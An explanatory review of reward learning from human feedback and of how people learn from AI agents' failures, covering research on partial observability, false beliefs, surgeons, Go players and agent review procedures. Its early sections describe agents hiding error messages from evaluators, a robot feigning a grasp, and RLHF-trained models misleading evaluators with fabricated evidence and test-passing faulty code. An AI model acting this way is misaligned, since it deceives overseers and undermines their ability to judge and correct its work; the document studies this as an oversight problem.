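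Averaged over a policy's runs, the apparent return minus the true return equals $E^+ - E^-$. The favoured policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimate $E^+$ or a lower underestimate $E^-$. This proof doesn't assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone, and it also covers DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

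In the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages, and a trusting reader will teach it to do so. In another version, successful installations leave no message. A reader who suspects that the assistant skipped the job will teach it to fill the log with unwanted details.

Real evaluators have also made this kind of mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators approved because it seemed to be holding the ball on video.

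### Correcting for what the person believes

If a program knew that the evaluators thought the hand was holding the ball, it could treat their approval as approval of grasping. Lang and Forré worked out when this kind of correction is possible. They describe each run by its features, such as the number of patches cleaned or vases broken. The program has to know three things:

- which features the person cares about
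- how much of each feature a run really contains, $f_i$
- how much of each feature the person believes it contains, $\hat f_i$

It doesn't know the value $w_i$ that the person places on each feature, and has to infer this from their feedback:

$$G = \sum_i f_i w_i, \qquad G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_i \hat f_i w_i$$

To keep the theory simple, Lang and Forré mostly assume that the person can score each run directly. Say the trusting observer gives run A a score of 2 and run B a score of 1.5. If $p$ is the value of a clean patch and $e$ the value of reaching the exit, then

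$$2p + e = 2, \qquad p + e = 1.5$$

which gives $p = 0.5$ and $e = 1$. The value of a broken vase, $v$, appears in neither equation because the observer saw no broken vase. It could be -1 or +10 and the scores would be the same. A program that settled on +10 would train the robot to smash every vase it could reach.

Now the observer watches a run in which the robot breaks a vase in full view, cleans nothing and leaves. They score it 0, so $e + v = 0$ and $v = -1$. The program can then calculate that run A was really worth $2 \times 0.5 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and rank it below B, even though the observer still doesn't know about the vase in A.

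More generally, the program can recover the true return if every set of values that fits the feedback gives each run the same true return. It can't if something important never enters the person's beliefs. In Lang and Forré's example, an evaluator never notices security flaws in code, so their feedback is consistent with a reward that favours such flaws. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that they do notice solves the problem. Prior knowledge about the person's values can sometimes solve it too.

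In practice, the program needs data showing that a vase broke off camera to correct the score for run A, and it could simply give that data to the observer instead. The method would be more useful if the information existed only in a form that people can't read. Lang and Forré suggest looking for it in the internal features of large pretrained models. These features wouldn't have to match the person's own concepts one for one, as long as weighted sums of them could reproduce both those concepts and the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré did not test this idea.

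Lang and colleagues tested a simpler form of belief modelling on four versions of the software example, using a simulated person whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while RLHF with belief modelling found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was still consistent with more than one return. They proved that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. When ambiguity remains, belief modelling can lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF.

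### False beliefs about the environment

Someone who sees everything can still misunderstand how the world works, and a better camera won't fix that. Shaheen, West and Zhang studied this problem in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), using a game in which an elf must reach a cookie without falling into holes. The elf loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. On slippery ground, the elf has a one-in-three chance of slipping towards the hole from any tile beside it, so crossing one such tile loses about 33 points on average. A detour of six extra steps is well worth it. On stable ground, walking beside a hole is safe and the detour wastes six points.

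Now suppose the ground is stable but the person believes it is slippery, and chooses the detour. Most reward-learning methods assume that the person understands the environment correctly, so they cannot attribute this choice to a mistaken belief. They may instead infer that the person dislikes edges or prefers longer routes, and train the agent to avoid good shortcuts.

The 211 participants, mostly university students, first saw pictures of both grassy and icy ground. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to grassy or icy maps and told them, again at random, that the ground was stable or slippery. Participants rated the risk of walking beside a hole and gave three kinds of feedback on planned routes. They chose between two routes, dragged points on a route to correct it, and placed obstacles that stopped the elf and made it replan. They never saw the elf move, so they could not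 learn from what happened.

People who read that the ground was slippery rated the edges as riskier, and their feedback favoured routes further from the holes. The part of the effect on feedback that was mediated by the risk ratings averaged 0.46 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65). It did not differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so asking for corrections instead of comparisons probably wouldn't avoid the problem.

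The instructions also changed feedback in ways the ratings did not explain. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions described the ground without specifying a route. The researchers did not train an agent on the feedback, so the trial does not show how much worse the agent would have become.

Some methods try to infer the person's beliefs and reward function together. Shaheen and colleagues describe earlier work by Gong and Zhang, who found that ignoring false beliefs can lead a program to infer the opposite of what the person wants. But feedback alone often can't distinguish a false belief from an unusual preference. Watching the agent might correct the belief, unless the person is so cautious that they always stop the agent before they can see that they were wrong.

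### When training makes wrong answers convincing

An agent trained on people's approval may also become harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgements of language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

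For the story questions, they tried one reward model trained on judgements of such arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

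RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their answers more often and made more mistakes:

| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
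| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on story questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not started putting in less effort.

The trained models' wrong answers contained more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

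When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actually being correct, the models answered correctly more often, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The reward may have been more flawed than it needed to be. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a post for ICLR, the conference that had published the original paper. They found that the training program had cut stories to about a tenth of their average length, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was.

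They reran the version with the general reward model. With a newer language model, a prompt to reason before answering, and the full story for both models, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's group that they had limited the reward model's information intentionally, because real evaluators also lack the time to check everything, but the original paper doesn't mention this reason.

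The original study still shows that its trained models fooled people more often, but it is much weaker evidence that well-built RLHF would do the same. The story task looks like another case of limited view. The reward model wasn't given the story, and the evaluators had three minutes for a text that takes about 15 minutes to read, so training favoured whatever sounded right to someone who couldn't check.

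Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that commercial systems trained on users' reactions have done so. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures; Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

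### When noisy feedback is good enough

Feedback doesn't have to be perfect if people's mistakes are random, because a program can average them out. An observer who sees the whole room prefers run B to run A 62% of the time, so they get it wrong in more than a third of comparisons. Yet after 100 independent comparisons, the chance that B doesn't have a majority is only about 1%. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that if people see everything and err in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, unlimited comparisons are enough to determine the return of every run, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

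Averaging over many comparisons doesn't correct errors caused by a limited view. If the vase breaks off camera, the same 100 comparisons give run A a majority about 99% of the time, and more comparisons make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. More observers don't help if they all watch through the same camera. A view that is noisy but hides nothing completely is less harmful, because comparisons can still reveal the true return if people reason well about what they see.

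Combining feedback from several people cancels out their false beliefs only if they are wrong in different directions. If most of them wrongly think the ground is slippery, the majority will vote for a detour.

Averaging people's feedback works worst when the agent's behaviour is persuasive, because training can make people's errors more frequent and push all those errors towards approval. In Wen and colleagues' study, between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the version, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the errors were not confined to a few gullible people.

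### What the person knows about the agent

Feedback also depends on what a person believes about the agent. The regret account of preferences assumes that people judge each move as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge each move by what they think this particular agent will do next. For example, a fast road along a cliff is a good choice for a car that drives perfectly. If a person prefers that road because they overestimate the car's ability, training may teach a car that drives poorly to take it.

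They tested this with simulated judges and an agent on a small grid with cliffs. When the agent followed its policy exactly, judges who expected no random moves trained it to an average return of 7.92, while those who expected some got between 1.71 and 3.49. When half of the agent's moves were random, judges who knew this got -7.36, compared with -8.45 for those who expected no random moves. But accurate beliefs weren't always best. With 10% random moves, judges who expected none got 3.11, while those who expected 10% got 1.47.

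In a separate study, people compared videos of fast and cautious driving, all of it legal. Some had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who saw the crash favored cautious driving more than those who saw the car drive well. The difference between these two groups was small but statistically significant, although neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video beforehand. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

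The quality of training depends partly on how well the person understands the agent. Lang and colleagues point out that someone who knew the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and who reasoned perfectly, could give correct feedback without watching the agent at all. Real people need to see what the agent does. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing them representative runs of the current policy throughout training. If a developer showed only the successes, people would overestimate the agent and might prefer behaviour that it can't carry out safely.

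## What counts as learning from an agent's failure

Showing people what an agent does will improve their feedback only if they learn something from watching it. Suppose a woman watches the cleaning robot drive into a vase and smash it. It is her room, and she wrote the robot's reward. She could learn three things:

- A vase stood in that corner, and a bump from the robot is enough to break one. This is a lesson about the task.
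- The robot doesn't detect vases, so it may hit others. This is a lesson about the agent.
- She set no penalty for breakage. This is a lesson about her instructions.

Each lesson helps with a different job. If she has to clean the room herself or set up another robot, she needs to know where the vases are and how easily they break. To predict what this robot will do in the next room, she needs to know what it can detect. To fix the reward, she needs to know what she left out of it.

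She can also learn one of these things and miss the others. If she moves the remaining vases out of the way, she has used what she learned about the room, but the robot may still smash the next vase she buys. She can also wrongly conclude that the robot can't detect vases, when it can and hit this one on a random exploratory move. A new belief counts as learning only if it is closer to the truth than the old one.

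### When losing trust is learning

She may learn none of these lessons and simply trust the robot less. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people distrusted algorithms and undervalued their performance, even after seeing evidence that the algorithms did better. A drop in trust may therefore be only a reaction to the crash.

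Whether a change in her expectations counts as learning depends on how reliable the robot really is. Suppose it breaks a vase in 10% of its runs, and before the crash she expected 2%. If she now expects 12%, she trusts the robot less, but her error has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 2, so she has learned something about the agent. If she now expects 60%, she also trusts it less, but her error has grown to 50 points, and she may stop using a robot that does its job nine times out of ten.

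She could also estimate about 10% by luck, if she loses about the same amount of trust after any failure. To test for this, an experimenter could show some people a robot that breaks vases in 10% of its runs and others a robot that does so in 40%. If both groups then expect the same rate, they have reacted to the failures without learning how reliable their own robot is.

### Four premises

The argument that people can learn from an agent's failures rests on four premises, and each needs its own evidence:

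1. The person notices the failure. Experimenters can ask people after each run whether anything went wrong, and include clean runs to catch those who always say yes.
2. She identifies the cause. Experimenters can plant a known fault, such as a missing penalty, and see whether people pick it out from other faults that would lead to the same crash.
3. The lesson holds in other cases. After watching the robot in one room, people should be right about rooms they haven't seen, including rooms where the robot will do fine.
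4. She acts on the lesson later, without help. With no replay, explanation or advice from the robot, she has to clean the room, predict the robot's moves or rewrite the reward, depending on the lesson.

If 80% of the people who reach each of the four steps get past it, only 41% ($0.8^4$) will use the lesson. A good score on an unaided test is the best evidence that someone has learned, but a bad score doesn't show which step failed, so the earlier steps need tests as well. Asking people whether they now understand the robot doesn't test any of the steps, because people can be confident and wrong.

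What counts as learning from failure also depends on the comparison. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) reviews experiments in which people learned less from getting an answer wrong than from getting it right, but more than from reading the question and answer together. A similar study of the robot could have one group watch crashes, another watch the same number of successful runs, and a third read a note saying that there is a vase in the corner. If the third group learns as much as the first, people didn't need to watch the crashes to learn what they did.

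Fishbach counts only better performance on a task as learning. That definition suits lessons about the task, but it is too narrow for people who work with agents. A woman who can now predict her robot's crashes has learned something, even if she cleans no better.

### Random failures and strange failures

One objection is that many of an agent's failures during training are partly random. The cleaning robot sometimes makes moves that its own table ranks as bad, so a crash may reveal little about how it decides. Suppose the woman starts out 90% sure that the robot detects vases. A robot that doesn't detect them would hit one in half of its runs. A fully trained robot that does would hit one in 1% of its runs. After a single crash, the probability that her robot doesn't detect vases is

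$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.85$$

Now suppose the robot is still exploring, and random moves make it hit a vase in 20% of its runs even if it can detect vases. The same crash then raises the probability that it can't detect them from 10% to only 22%.

This limits what she can learn about the agent from one crash, but not what she can learn about the task, because the vase breaks whether or not the move was random. By watching a robot explore, she also sees the results of moves she would never try herself, and she loses nothing if the vases are simulated. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020) describe learning from other people's failures as safe for a similar reason.

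People who have the information may not use it, though. Fishbach describes a game with three closed boxes, which contain a win of 80 cents, a win of 20 cents and a loss of 20 cents. Before choosing a box, players can ask where the small win is or where the loss is. A player who knows where the loss is will choose between the two wins and get 50 cents on average. A player who knows where the small win is does best by choosing one of the other two boxes, and gets 30 cents on average. About a third of players still preferred to find out where the small win was.

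Agents also fail in ways people would not. Most people would walk round a vase without thinking, so watching a cleaning robot hit one won't make them better at cleaning a room. Likewise, the learned exploit that defeated superhuman Go programs is of little use against a human opponent.

This objection is often right when the goal is to learn about the task. But someone who supervises the robot still needs to know about failures that only a robot would produce. Such failures can also help people find mistakes in the instructions. A human cleaner rewarded for every crossing of a dirt patch would still clean it once and move on, because people can guess what the designer wanted. Anyone who sees the robot repeatedly step on and off the patch can tell that something is wrong with the reward.

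### Surgeons and their colleagues' failures

People also learn from each other's failures. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, studied 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years. The surgeons were learning a new kind of bypass operation, in which the heart keeps beating. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, which happened in about 3% of cases.

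The researchers estimated how the odds of a patient's death changed with the surgeon's experience, after adjusting for the patient's health, the surgeon, the hospital and the date. Each earlier death among colleagues' patients at the same hospital lowered the odds by about 3.5% (a factor of $e^{-0.0354}$). Each earlier death among the surgeon's own patients raised them by about 19% (a factor of $e^{0.1709}$), and each of the surgeon's own successes lowered them by about 0.7%.

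An increase of one standard deviation in colleagues' failures was associated with outcomes that were 37.5% better, but this result is only marginally significant (p < 0.10, when researchers usually require 0.05). The difference between colleagues' failures and colleagues' successes is about as uncertain (p = 0.08). Deaths at other hospitals had no detectable effect, which makes it less likely that the pattern reflects general progress in the technique. But KC and colleagues didn't know what surgeons saw or heard of each other's operations. A hospital might also have changed its procedures after a death, which could have improved everyone's results without any surgeon working out what had gone wrong.

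KC and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, which describes how people assign causes. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on a lack of effort or ability, so they see less to correct in their own actions. This habit can also make them misjudge others. In one experiment, people rated basketball players as less capable when the players had to shoot on a badly lit court, even though the researchers had assigned the courts at random. Someone who watches a robot crash may blame the robot for a fault in the room or the reward.

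Later studies of surgeons are less discouraging about people's own failures. *Giving up learning from failures?* (Lee and Park, 2024) found that 307 Californian surgeons learned from their own failures, but only up to a threshold. *The effect of failure on performance over time* (Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos, 2020) examined 4,306 heart operations at a European hospital and found that failures led to better performance over time, as measured by shorter hospital stays. It also found that recent failures harmed performance, though less so when surgeons worked in familiar teams. The marginal result on colleagues' failures needs replication more than these findings do, particularly since Gino has faced allegations of data fraud over other papers, which Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* discusses.

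### Do people tune out their own failures?

Researchers can control what people see in a laboratory experiment, but not when they study hospital records. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,674 people. In one version, participants saw two symbols from an invented script and guessed which one stood for an animal. The researchers randomly told some people that they were right and others that they were wrong. Because there were only two symbols, either message revealed the answer. Participants then took a test in which they had to pick which of the same two symbols stood for a non-living object.

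People who were told they were wrong scored 59% on the test, compared with 80% for those who were told they were right, according to The Ladders, a careers website. Among telemarketers who answered questions about customer service, the scores were 48% and 62%, so the failure group did no better than guessing. In another experiment, people who received failure feedback remembered fewer of their own answers than people who received no feedback. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that failure hurts people's self-esteem and makes them stop paying attention.

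In the experiment closest to watching an agent, half of the participants watched someone else play. These observers learned as much from the player's failures as from the player's successes. In their review, *You Think Failure is Hard?*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach therefore recommend learning from other people's failures, which don't threaten the observer's self-esteem.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect but found that it depends on the conditions. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, ran two experiments with 520 people in total. When participants were paid for each correct test answer, the failure group scored 1.23 standard deviations below the success group. When they instead started with the full amount and lost money for each wrong answer, the gap fell to 0.26 and was no longer significant, although the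 actual payments were the same. In the second experiment, showing everyone the correct answer reduced the gap from 0.71 to 0.31. That reduction was not quite significant (p = 0.084), so the evidence for loss framing is stronger than the evidence for showing the answer.

*Learning from failure* (2024) adds six experiments with 1,306 people. The effect appeared again whether the feedback was about the person or the task, and whether people expected the task to be easy or hard. It disappeared when the task followed a rule and the researchers briefly taught that rule after giving feedback. In some of those conditions, people who had failed learned new material better than people who had succeeded.

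Researchers also dispute whether the symbol test measures learning at all. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out that people who learn nothing from the feedback may stick to their first guess. Someone who guessed that the left-hand symbol was the animal will then pick the right-hand symbol as the non-living object. That answer counts as correct if the first guess was correct, and as incorrect if it was not.

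To see how much this matters, let $p$ be the share of people who learn the answer, the same in both groups, and $c$ the share of the others who stick to their first guess. The average scores are then

$$\text{after success: } p + (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{after failure: } p + (1-p)(1-c)$$

If 39% of each group learn and 67% of the rest are consistent, the groups score 80% and 59%, the same scores The Ladders reports, even though both learned equally well. The commentary also describes an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving people any feedback.

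*Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure"* concedes that consistency may explain results in some tasks, but argues that it doesn't explain the original ones. That explanation would require people to think they should stick to their first intuition instead of updating it. But in the 2026 review, Fishbach lists the tendency to stay consistent as one of two obstacles in this task, alongside the threat to self-esteem. The experiments show that people often score lower after failure, but not how much of the gap is a difference in learning.

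The observers' result fits either explanation, because they had no self-esteem to protect and no first guess of their own to stick to. The woman watching the robot is in a similar position when she learns where the vase stood or what the robot can detect. Learning that she left out a penalty is different, because that mistake was hers. If people do stop paying attention to their own failures, they may find lessons about their instructions harder to learn than lessons about the agent. None of these experiments tested that. The participants also didn't have to work out what caused a failure, since the feedback gave them the answer.

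### Go players learned from programs that won

Professional players of Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory, improved markedly after encountering stronger programs. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and programs stronger than any professional became publicly available in 2017.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier. The move that broke with all earlier games was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than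 other moves before superhuman programs arrived, and 0.09 points worse afterwards.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched the program's choice, the improvement remained. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so memorised openings can't be the whole explanation.

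Choi and colleagues analysed the first thirty moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, or 749,190 moves. Before the program Leela was released in February 2017, each move by a professional lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the best move available. After the release, this loss shrank by 0.756 points, or 30.5%. Players made fewer large errors and more often chose the move the program ranked first. Professionals may not use programs during matches, so they must have made these better moves themselves.

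Neither study proves that the programs caused the improvement. Choi and colleagues had no record of which players trained with the programs and no comparison group known to have trained without them. But they found that players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, which makes sense if younger players used the programs more.

Even if the programs caused all of the improvement, that would not show that players learned from an agent's failures. Players mainly studied the moves that programs recommended and the estimated chance of winning after each one. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, described looking at a program's suggestions, reviewing other positions and using the program to predict opponents' moves. If players did learn from failures, the failures were probably their own, since a program can show how much a bad move lowers the chance of winning.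 To test whether players learn from an agent's failures, researchers could have some players study games that a program lost and others study games that it won, then compare how well the two groups play unaided.

The Go results support two of the premises. People can apply what they learn from an agent to new positions, and can do so later without the agent's help. But the Go players had less to work out than someone who watches an agent fail, because the program marks the best move and a player can adopt it without knowing why it is good. In the two-symbol experiments, a wrong answer also revealed the right one. In Go, a player typically has around 250 possible moves, so knowing that one of them lost the game leaves about 249 others. The player still has to find out which would have been better, and whether that move caused the loss.

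## Finding the cause of a failure

To prevent another broken vase, someone watching the cleaning robot has to work out whether the cause was a missing penalty, too little practice or a random move.

### How much one broken vase reveals

Random moves cause more breakages than people might expect. Suppose a fully trained robot still moves at random 10% of the time, choosing equally among four directions. On its way to the exit it passes ten cells that each have one vase beside them. At each of these cells, the chance of a random move into the vase is $0.1 \times 1/4$, or 2.5%. If we ignore the occasional random step that takes the robot off its route, the chance that it breaks a vase during the run is

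$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{10} \approx 0.22$$

A robot with a perfect table therefore breaks a vase in more than one run in five, so a single breakage is weak evidence of a flaw in its policy. Three such runs in a row would happen by chance only about 1% of the time ($0.22^3$), so someone who watched just those three would have good reason to suspect the table or the reward. The same streak would not be suspicious among 100 runs, where about one is expected by chance.

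Three runs that break the same vase are much stronger evidence of a fault than three runs that each break a different one. The chance that random moves break the same vase in three given runs is about $10 \times 0.025^3$, or 1 in 6,400.

Even then, breakages caused by a missing penalty look the same as those caused by a lack of practice. More training would distinguish the two causes, because it should make breakages rarer only if the reward penalises them.

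### What people infer from watching a robot learn

Few people would work out these odds while watching a robot. To find out what people do infer, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed them recordings of agents in training in *Can You See How I Learn?*. The viewers imagined that they were teachers, but they couldn't actually intervene, so their feedback couldn't change the behaviour they were trying to interpret.

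The researchers began by interviewing nine people, five of them students who knew some reinforcement learning. The participants watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake with holes in it, and said aloud what they thought was going on in its "brain". Their remarks fell into four themes:

- **Goals:** what the agent is trying to achieve, such as finding the quickest way across.
- **Knowledge:** what it has found out, such as which tiles to avoid.
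- **Decision making:** how it chooses a move, for example by trying things out or following a system.
- **Learning mechanisms:** how experience changes it, for example by linking actions to situations.

Some of these inferences were wrong and could mislead someone looking for a fault. For instance, people thought that the agent wanted to cross as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Someone who believes this will mistake a fall for a lapse by a careful agent.

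The main study had 34 online participants and two robots, the cleaning robot and a simulated arm that had to push a box of medicine across a table to a patient. Participants read a short introduction to reinforcement learning and a description of each robot's rewards. They then watched three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training. After each clip they estimated, in percent, how much of the task the robot had learned, and answered an open question on each of the four themes. The open questions produced 816 answers, which the researchers split into 1,105 statements.

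The same themes came up, although the researchers had replaced the human-like figure on the lake with a plain robot icon and no longer asked about a brain. Participants described the robots much as they would describe a person learning. They explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning as the mechanism in only eight cases.

They were better at judging progress. Their average estimate rose from clip to clip for both robots, as did the rewards the robots earned. They also correctly judged that the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the arm later. People may expect any robot to look better in a later clip, but that expectation would not tell them which robot was learning faster.

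In a later paper, *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert and colleagues went back to the same 816 answers and looked for misunderstandings. They found three patterns:

- Many observers took exploration for aimlessness, or for a sign that the robot wasn't learning at all.
- Observers overlooked gradual improvement. One thought that the robot had gained knowledge over three attempts and then lost it when it made another mistake.
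- Observers thought that the robot had its priorities wrong, for example that it cared so much about avoiding furniture that it got stuck.

The paper illustrates these patterns with quotations and does not count them, so it is hard to say how common each one was.

These findings can be consistent with the accurate estimates of progress, because an average can be right when most individuals are wrong. For example, if a robot has learned 20% of a task, and half of the observers say 0% while the other half say 40%, the average is correct even though every observer is wrong.

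The two analyses also measured different things. The researchers calculated actual progress from the rewards the robots collected, and much of that is visible on screen as clean floors and unbroken vases. So the estimates show that people can tell how well a robot is performing, but not that they can detect changes in its table, which may go on for thousands of steps before its behaviour improves. An observer can fairly rate performance in an early clip at 5% and still wrongly conclude that the robot can't learn. A trainer who believes that may interrupt useful exploration or rewrite a reward that was fine.

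### A signal for hidden learning

Hilpert and colleagues propose to make this hidden learning visible with a signal they call Insight. It is the average size of the robot's last few temporal-difference errors, the corrections that drive its learning:

$$\text{Insight}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \delta_{t-i} \rvert$$

For the cleaning robot, $N$ is 5. Suppose a new robot crosses four cells of bare floor with no error and then breaks a vase, which gives an error of -1. Insight rises from 0 to 0.2. Finding the exit for the first time would have the same effect, because the formula ignores the error's sign. A robot might show this signal to its trainer as something like an "aha!" expression, to indicate that it has learned from what just happened.

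To test the signal, the researchers ran the cleaning robot through 300 episodes, five times over. Insight peaked early and faded as the robot's policy settled, but it stayed highest at the vases. Each crash corrects only a tenth of the remaining error, so after ten crashes at the same spot, about 35% of the original error would remain ($0.9^{10}$). A robot that has learned to avoid vases rarely gets that many chances to correct its estimate.

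The Insight signal could help to separate some causes of a failure, such as a robot driving through a vase. If the designer left out the penalty for breakage, a trained robot's prediction would already be accurate, so Insight would barely change when the vase broke. A sharp rise would suggest that the reward does penalise breakage and that the robot's estimate was wrong. But the rise wouldn't show whether the robot lacked practice or made a random move, because a trained robot that seldom hits vases would also estimate the result poorly.

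Large errors don't always mean that a robot is improving, either. On a slippery floor, the same move can have different results each time, so the errors would continue after the robot had learned all it could. The whole test took place in simulation, with no human observers, so nobody yet knows whether people would understand the signal or teach better with it.

### Revising the wrong decision

Causes are harder to trace when many decisions lead to one result. Parakh and Feigh studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), using a naval game in which the player had two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and the other how many to send against the enemy's. Both advisers had learned by reinforcement learning and sometimes gave poor advice.

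The player had five aircraft and made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds to think each time. Each decision consisted of two numbers, so a game could involve as many as 14. Players could see a running score, but each decision changed the situation for the next one, so the score didn't show which decisions had affected the result most. A learning agent has the same difficulty when a reward arrives at the end of a long run. The agent can learn how much credit to give earlier decisions over thousands of attempts, whereas these players had six games.

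Parakh and Feigh analysed the games of 26 people. Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence and much less on the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, probably because each aircraft stayed active for no more than two minutes. The defence adviser tended instead to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived.

Yet many players changed the timing of their attack after a loss. Among players who kept the same defence from one game to the next, those who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a loss but usually didn't after a win (p = 0.002). Players also moved towards more cautious strategies after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), although many of them would have scored higher with a riskier defence.

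Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on too little defence. Delaying the attack kept more aircraft in reserve, which seemed like a fix, but the defenders still went out at the wrong time. If so, the players were roughly right about where the problem was, but they changed how many aircraft they held back instead of when they sent the defenders out.

The evidence that players blamed the wrong adviser is weaker. Parakh and Feigh asked players after each game whether either adviser had made a bad suggestion, but they did not analyse the answers and instead inferred what players believed from how they played. They also judged decisions only against the strategy that had scored best in these games and the advice the AI gave when it played without a person. Once a player departed from that advice, the game took a different course and the advisers recommended different things.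 Difficulty changed between games too, so some players may have lost mainly because the enemy was stronger, which no change of strategy would have addressed.

### A procedure for reviewing an agent

The naval players had to invent their own way of looking for mistakes. In the mid-1970s the US Army developed a standard method for this, the after-action review, in which soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it for a person who is assessing an AI agent. It has seven steps:

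1. A facilitator explains the task and how the review will work.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor says what should happen next.
4. The assessor watches the agent and describes what it did.
5. The assessor says why it did that, and consults an explanation of the agent's decision.
6. The assessor says what they would change, and whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them.
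7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for a series of decisions, the assessor sums up what went well, what went badly and what to do differently.

Step 3 commits people to an expectation before they see the result. Someone who has said the robot should turn left at the vase will find it harder to decide afterwards that driving straight on was reasonable.

Researchers developed the procedure because explanations alone had given disappointing results. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which 124 people studied an agent that played a simple strategy game. One group saw which parts of the screen most influenced the agent, another saw the rewards it expected, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's decision making significantly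 better than the group that saw neither.

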